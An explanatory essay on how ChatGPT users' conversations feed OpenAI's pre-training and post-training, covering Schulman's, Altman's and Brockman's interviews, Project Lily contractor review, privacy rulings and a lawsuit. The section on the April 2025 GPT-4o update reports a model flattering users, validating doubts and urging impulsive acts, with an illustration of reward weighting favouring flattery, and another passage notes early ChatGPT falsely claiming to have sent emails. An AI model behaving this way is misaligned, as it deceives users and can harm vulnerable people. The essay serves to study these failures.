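GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022, Altman recalled in the technology and business strategy newsletter Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (March 2025). ChatGPT came out three months later, so GPT-4's pre-training cannot have included the public's ChatGPT conversations. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman remembered that the model could already answer almost any question sensibly that summer and got the top mark in an American school biology exam. OpenAI might have used some text from API customers, which its rules then allowed, but it evidently did not need hundreds of millions of people's chats to build a model that capable.

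OpenAI has far more chats to draw on now than it did when it trained GPT-4. Cox put ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million in September 2026. If each of them typed only 200 words a week, they would produce over nine trillion words a year, which is on the same scale as the trillions of tokens in OpenAI's training datasets. Much of this text would teach a model little about the world, because people mostly bring ChatGPT questions and unfinished drafts. It would also be full of personal details.

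OpenAI has a motive to look for new text. John Schulman, a co-founder who then led its post-training work, acknowledged in a May 2024 interview with the podcaster Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that the limited supply of data posed "some challenges". He saw a case for having models learn more from their own output, which was arguably better than most of the web, but he did not suggest using users' chats. Altman and Brockman did not mention pre-training on chats in their interviews either. OpenAI's statement that it "primarily" uses other data for pre-training is weak evidence that chats matter much at this stage.

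### Material for post-training

The case that users' conversations matter is much stronger for post-training. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", unless they opt out. It also told users that sharing content made its models more accurate and "better at solving your specific problems". That last phrase is misleading as a description of training, because training changes the model for everyone. A user with an unusual problem may get no particular benefit from having shared it.

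Schulman gave a rough idea of how much post-training can achieve. By May 2024, GPT-4 scored about 100 points higher than the original version on Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess in which people choose between the answers of two models. A lead of $d$ points gives an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

so people would prefer the newer version about 64% of the time. Schulman told Patel that most of the gain came from post-training. Among the causes he listed better data, more data, different kinds of annotation, and repeated rounds of "deploying and collecting new data". Deployment brings in users, so this is probably a reference to their conversations, at least in part. But he named several causes that add up, and he didn't say how much each contributed.

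OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety document it published with that model in August 2025, lists among the training sources information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". That description doesn't show how much of the information came from users.

When Patel asked whether better post-training gave a company a lasting advantage over its rivals, Schulman credited skilled people, accumulated research and knowledge held only within the organisation. He did not mention user data. He added that smaller companies could catch up "to a large extent" by training on the answers of someone else's model. If so, a company can build a good assistant without having many users itself. Users' conversations may still matter, though, because the copied answers carry over whatever the original model learned from its users.

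Schulman also said that some problems take little data to fix. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi. His team wrote or collected roughly 30 examples in which the assistant explained that it could not do such things, and mixed them into the rest of the training data. The model then stopped making similar claims about abilities the examples had not mentioned. He expected stronger models to need fewer examples. InstructGPT had also needed little data, only tens of thousands of prompts.

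ChatGPT's own history also supports this. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had about 200 testers before the launch and had to pay them to use ChatGPT. The company had already learned from its API customers' prompts, but the first ChatGPT attracted its enormous audience before OpenAI could learn from them.

### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on users' ratings and made it worse. Soon after OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, users found that ChatGPT praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

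On 2 May 2025, OpenAI published an explanation of what had happened, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI noted can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

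A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward model gives an honest answer 5 points and a flattering one 4, while a second model, trained on users' ratings, gives the honest answer 1 point and the flattering one 3. If OpenAI multiplies the second score by a weight $w$ and adds it to the first, the totals are

$$R_{\text{honest}} = 5 + w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 4 + 3w$$

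The honest answer gets the higher total reward as long as $w$ is below 0.5. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though the main reward model still scores the honest answer higher. OpenAI did not publish the reward weights it actually used.

Before the release, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small share of users who got it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured flattery, and it went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were a poor check on the ratings because both largely measured whether people liked an answer at the time.

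OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat problems of this kind as a reason to block future releases.

The episode is good evidence that user feedback can noticeably change a model that a vast number of people use, though not that more feedback makes the model better. A year earlier, Schulman had told Patel that this kind of training felt "very safe" because the model was only trying to produce a message that would please a human. With GPT-4o, the aim of pleasing people turned out to be the problem. Cox reports that several lawsuits allege the model's flattery contributed to users' suicides.

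OpenAI trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy. According to the system card, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy on conversations "representative of production data" and used the scores as a reward signal. That phrase could mean real chats or artificial ones made to resemble them.

### Project Lily

OpenAI also pays people to judge answers to users' real prompts. In Project Lily, which Cox revealed on 14 September 2026, hundreds of contractors read prompts and sometimes whole conversations, then rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. Internal documents show that the contractors were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human-like. Paid reviewers can correct sycophancy, which users' own ratings had encouraged.

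Whole conversations may be especially useful for training. Schulman said in 2024 that OpenAI tended to train on one message at a time, which could favour long answers, because a short reply that leaves room for a follow-up question looks incomplete on its own. A reviewer who sees the whole exchange can judge whether the short reply worked.

The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says its Privacy Filter removes personal information first. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that they can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. If the tenant's letter reached a reviewer, the filter might have masked her name and address while the summary still mentioned her two children and her city. OpenAI's documentation warns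 that the filter may remove too little when it has limited context, and a short prompt provides little context.

Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that they did not think users knew people were reading their chats. 404 Media, the news site that published the story, asked OpenAI where it had told users this. Constantin writes that OpenAI did not answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. Some users may have remembered the warning about reviewers that ChatGPT once showed to new users, though they may have seen it years earlier.

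Constantin argues that European law required OpenAI to tell people when it collected their conversations. In a September 2025 ruling, EDPS v SRB, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation must inform people before it passes their data on, even if the recipient can't identify them. On that reading, OpenAI must tell users about the contractors even if it removes usernames. The ruling doesn't settle whether OpenAI's existing notices were clear enough.

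Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI later in September, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. A court would have to approve the class before the two could represent other users.

Contractors could plausibly read millions of conversations a year. If 300 contractors each read 50 a day for 250 days, they would read 3.75 million. That would be only about one in 12,000 of all conversations, even if 900 million people each started just one a week.

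OpenAI could surely find that many conversations among people who had agreed to share them, but volunteers may not be typical users. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from October 2025, Altman said he had learned from the launch of GPT-5 how differently AI enthusiasts on Twitter and most other people use the product. An opt-out default gives OpenAI a broader sample than an appeal for volunteers would. This is probably the best practical argument for the default, though Altman did not make it. OpenAI could also try to correct the bias by paying a balanced group of volunteers.

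### Finding out what to fix

Sometimes OpenAI mainly needs to know that a problem or a demand exists. Altman told Stratechery in March 2025 that developers using the Playground kept trying to chat with models that OpenAI had not designed for conversation. OpenAI had already considered a chatbot, and this showed that people wanted one, which helped lead to ChatGPT. OpenAI noticed the demand from how customers behaved and did not need to train on anything they wrote.

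Similarly, someone had to notice the false claims about sent emails, but about 30 examples were enough to correct them. Schulman did not say whether users, testers or his own team had noticed them. Having many users helps because they run into rare faults that a few hundred testers would miss. OpenAI can then have contractors write the corrective examples, without putting the original conversations into a training set.

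Discussing GPT-5, Altman told Stratechery in October 2025 that OpenAI both listened to users and looked at data on what they did, and that he cared more about the data. But when the two disagreed, he thought users' stories were often right and deserved a closer look. The flattering version of GPT-4o is an example, since it did well in A/B tests even though the complaints about it were correct.

### Memory and loyalty

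Altman's strongest statement about the value of users was about OpenAI's business. In March 2025, Stratechery asked him whether a site with a billion daily users or the most advanced model would be worth more in five years, and he chose the site. He expected all but the very best models to become cheap and interchangeable, and he described people signing in to other services with a "personal AI that's gotten to know you" over the years. In October he again said that people would want one AI service that would "still know you" wherever they used it.

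An assistant's memory of a user's work, family and preferences would give her a reason not to switch to a rival, and OpenAI can offer that memory even if she has opted out of training. Brockman told Stratechery that models had gone surprisingly far by writing notes to themselves in a "scratchpad". He considered it a detail whether memories must become part of a model's weights.

Brockman also responded to the suggestion that ChatGPT's popularity had been a disadvantage because it used up computing power and distracted OpenAI from business customers. He agreed that this was partly true and that OpenAI had been late to agents, but argued that "this billion users is an investment" that would prove worthwhile as models improved. He was talking about moving an existing audience from simple chat to agents that book tickets or do office work, helped by an AI that understands what each user is trying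 to do. He was not talking about training data, though the quote could be read that way out of context.

### Interests and measurement

All these speakers had reasons to emphasise some kinds of value over others. Stratechery interviews Altman as it would the head of a listed company, and an audience interested in OpenAI's business wants to hear that competitors would find it hard to attract its users. Altman also has a reason not to dwell on training. In October 2025 he called ChatGPT "intensely personal and private" for its users, and said that adding social features might have made them hesitate to discuss their deepest problems with it. A reminder that contractors may read those discussions could have the same effect. OpenAI has the opposite incentive on its page about model improvement, because people are more likely to leave the setting on if they believe it helps.

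OpenAI's actions are somewhat better evidence than its executives' statements. It pays hundreds of reviewers and gives developers free tokens in exchange for their data, so it must expect some benefit. Anthropic, one of its main rivals, also began using consumer chats for training in 2025. Neither company's behaviour shows how large the benefit is, and even a small improvement might justify training on conversations a company already has.

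The direct way to measure how much users' conversations matter would be to post-train the same pre-trained model twice, once with those conversations and once with the same number of prompts written by contractors. People who did not know which version was which could compare the answers. Researchers call this an ablation. Schulman told Patel that ablations of pre-training data were hard to do at GPT-4's size, because nobody can afford to train many such models, and results from small models may not hold for large ones. Post-training used much less computing than pre-training when he spoke in 2024, so an ablation of post-training data would have cost far less. OpenAI gave no such comparison when it told users in March 2026 that their conversations improve ChatGPT, so they cannot tell from its explanation how much worse the model would be if most of them opted out.
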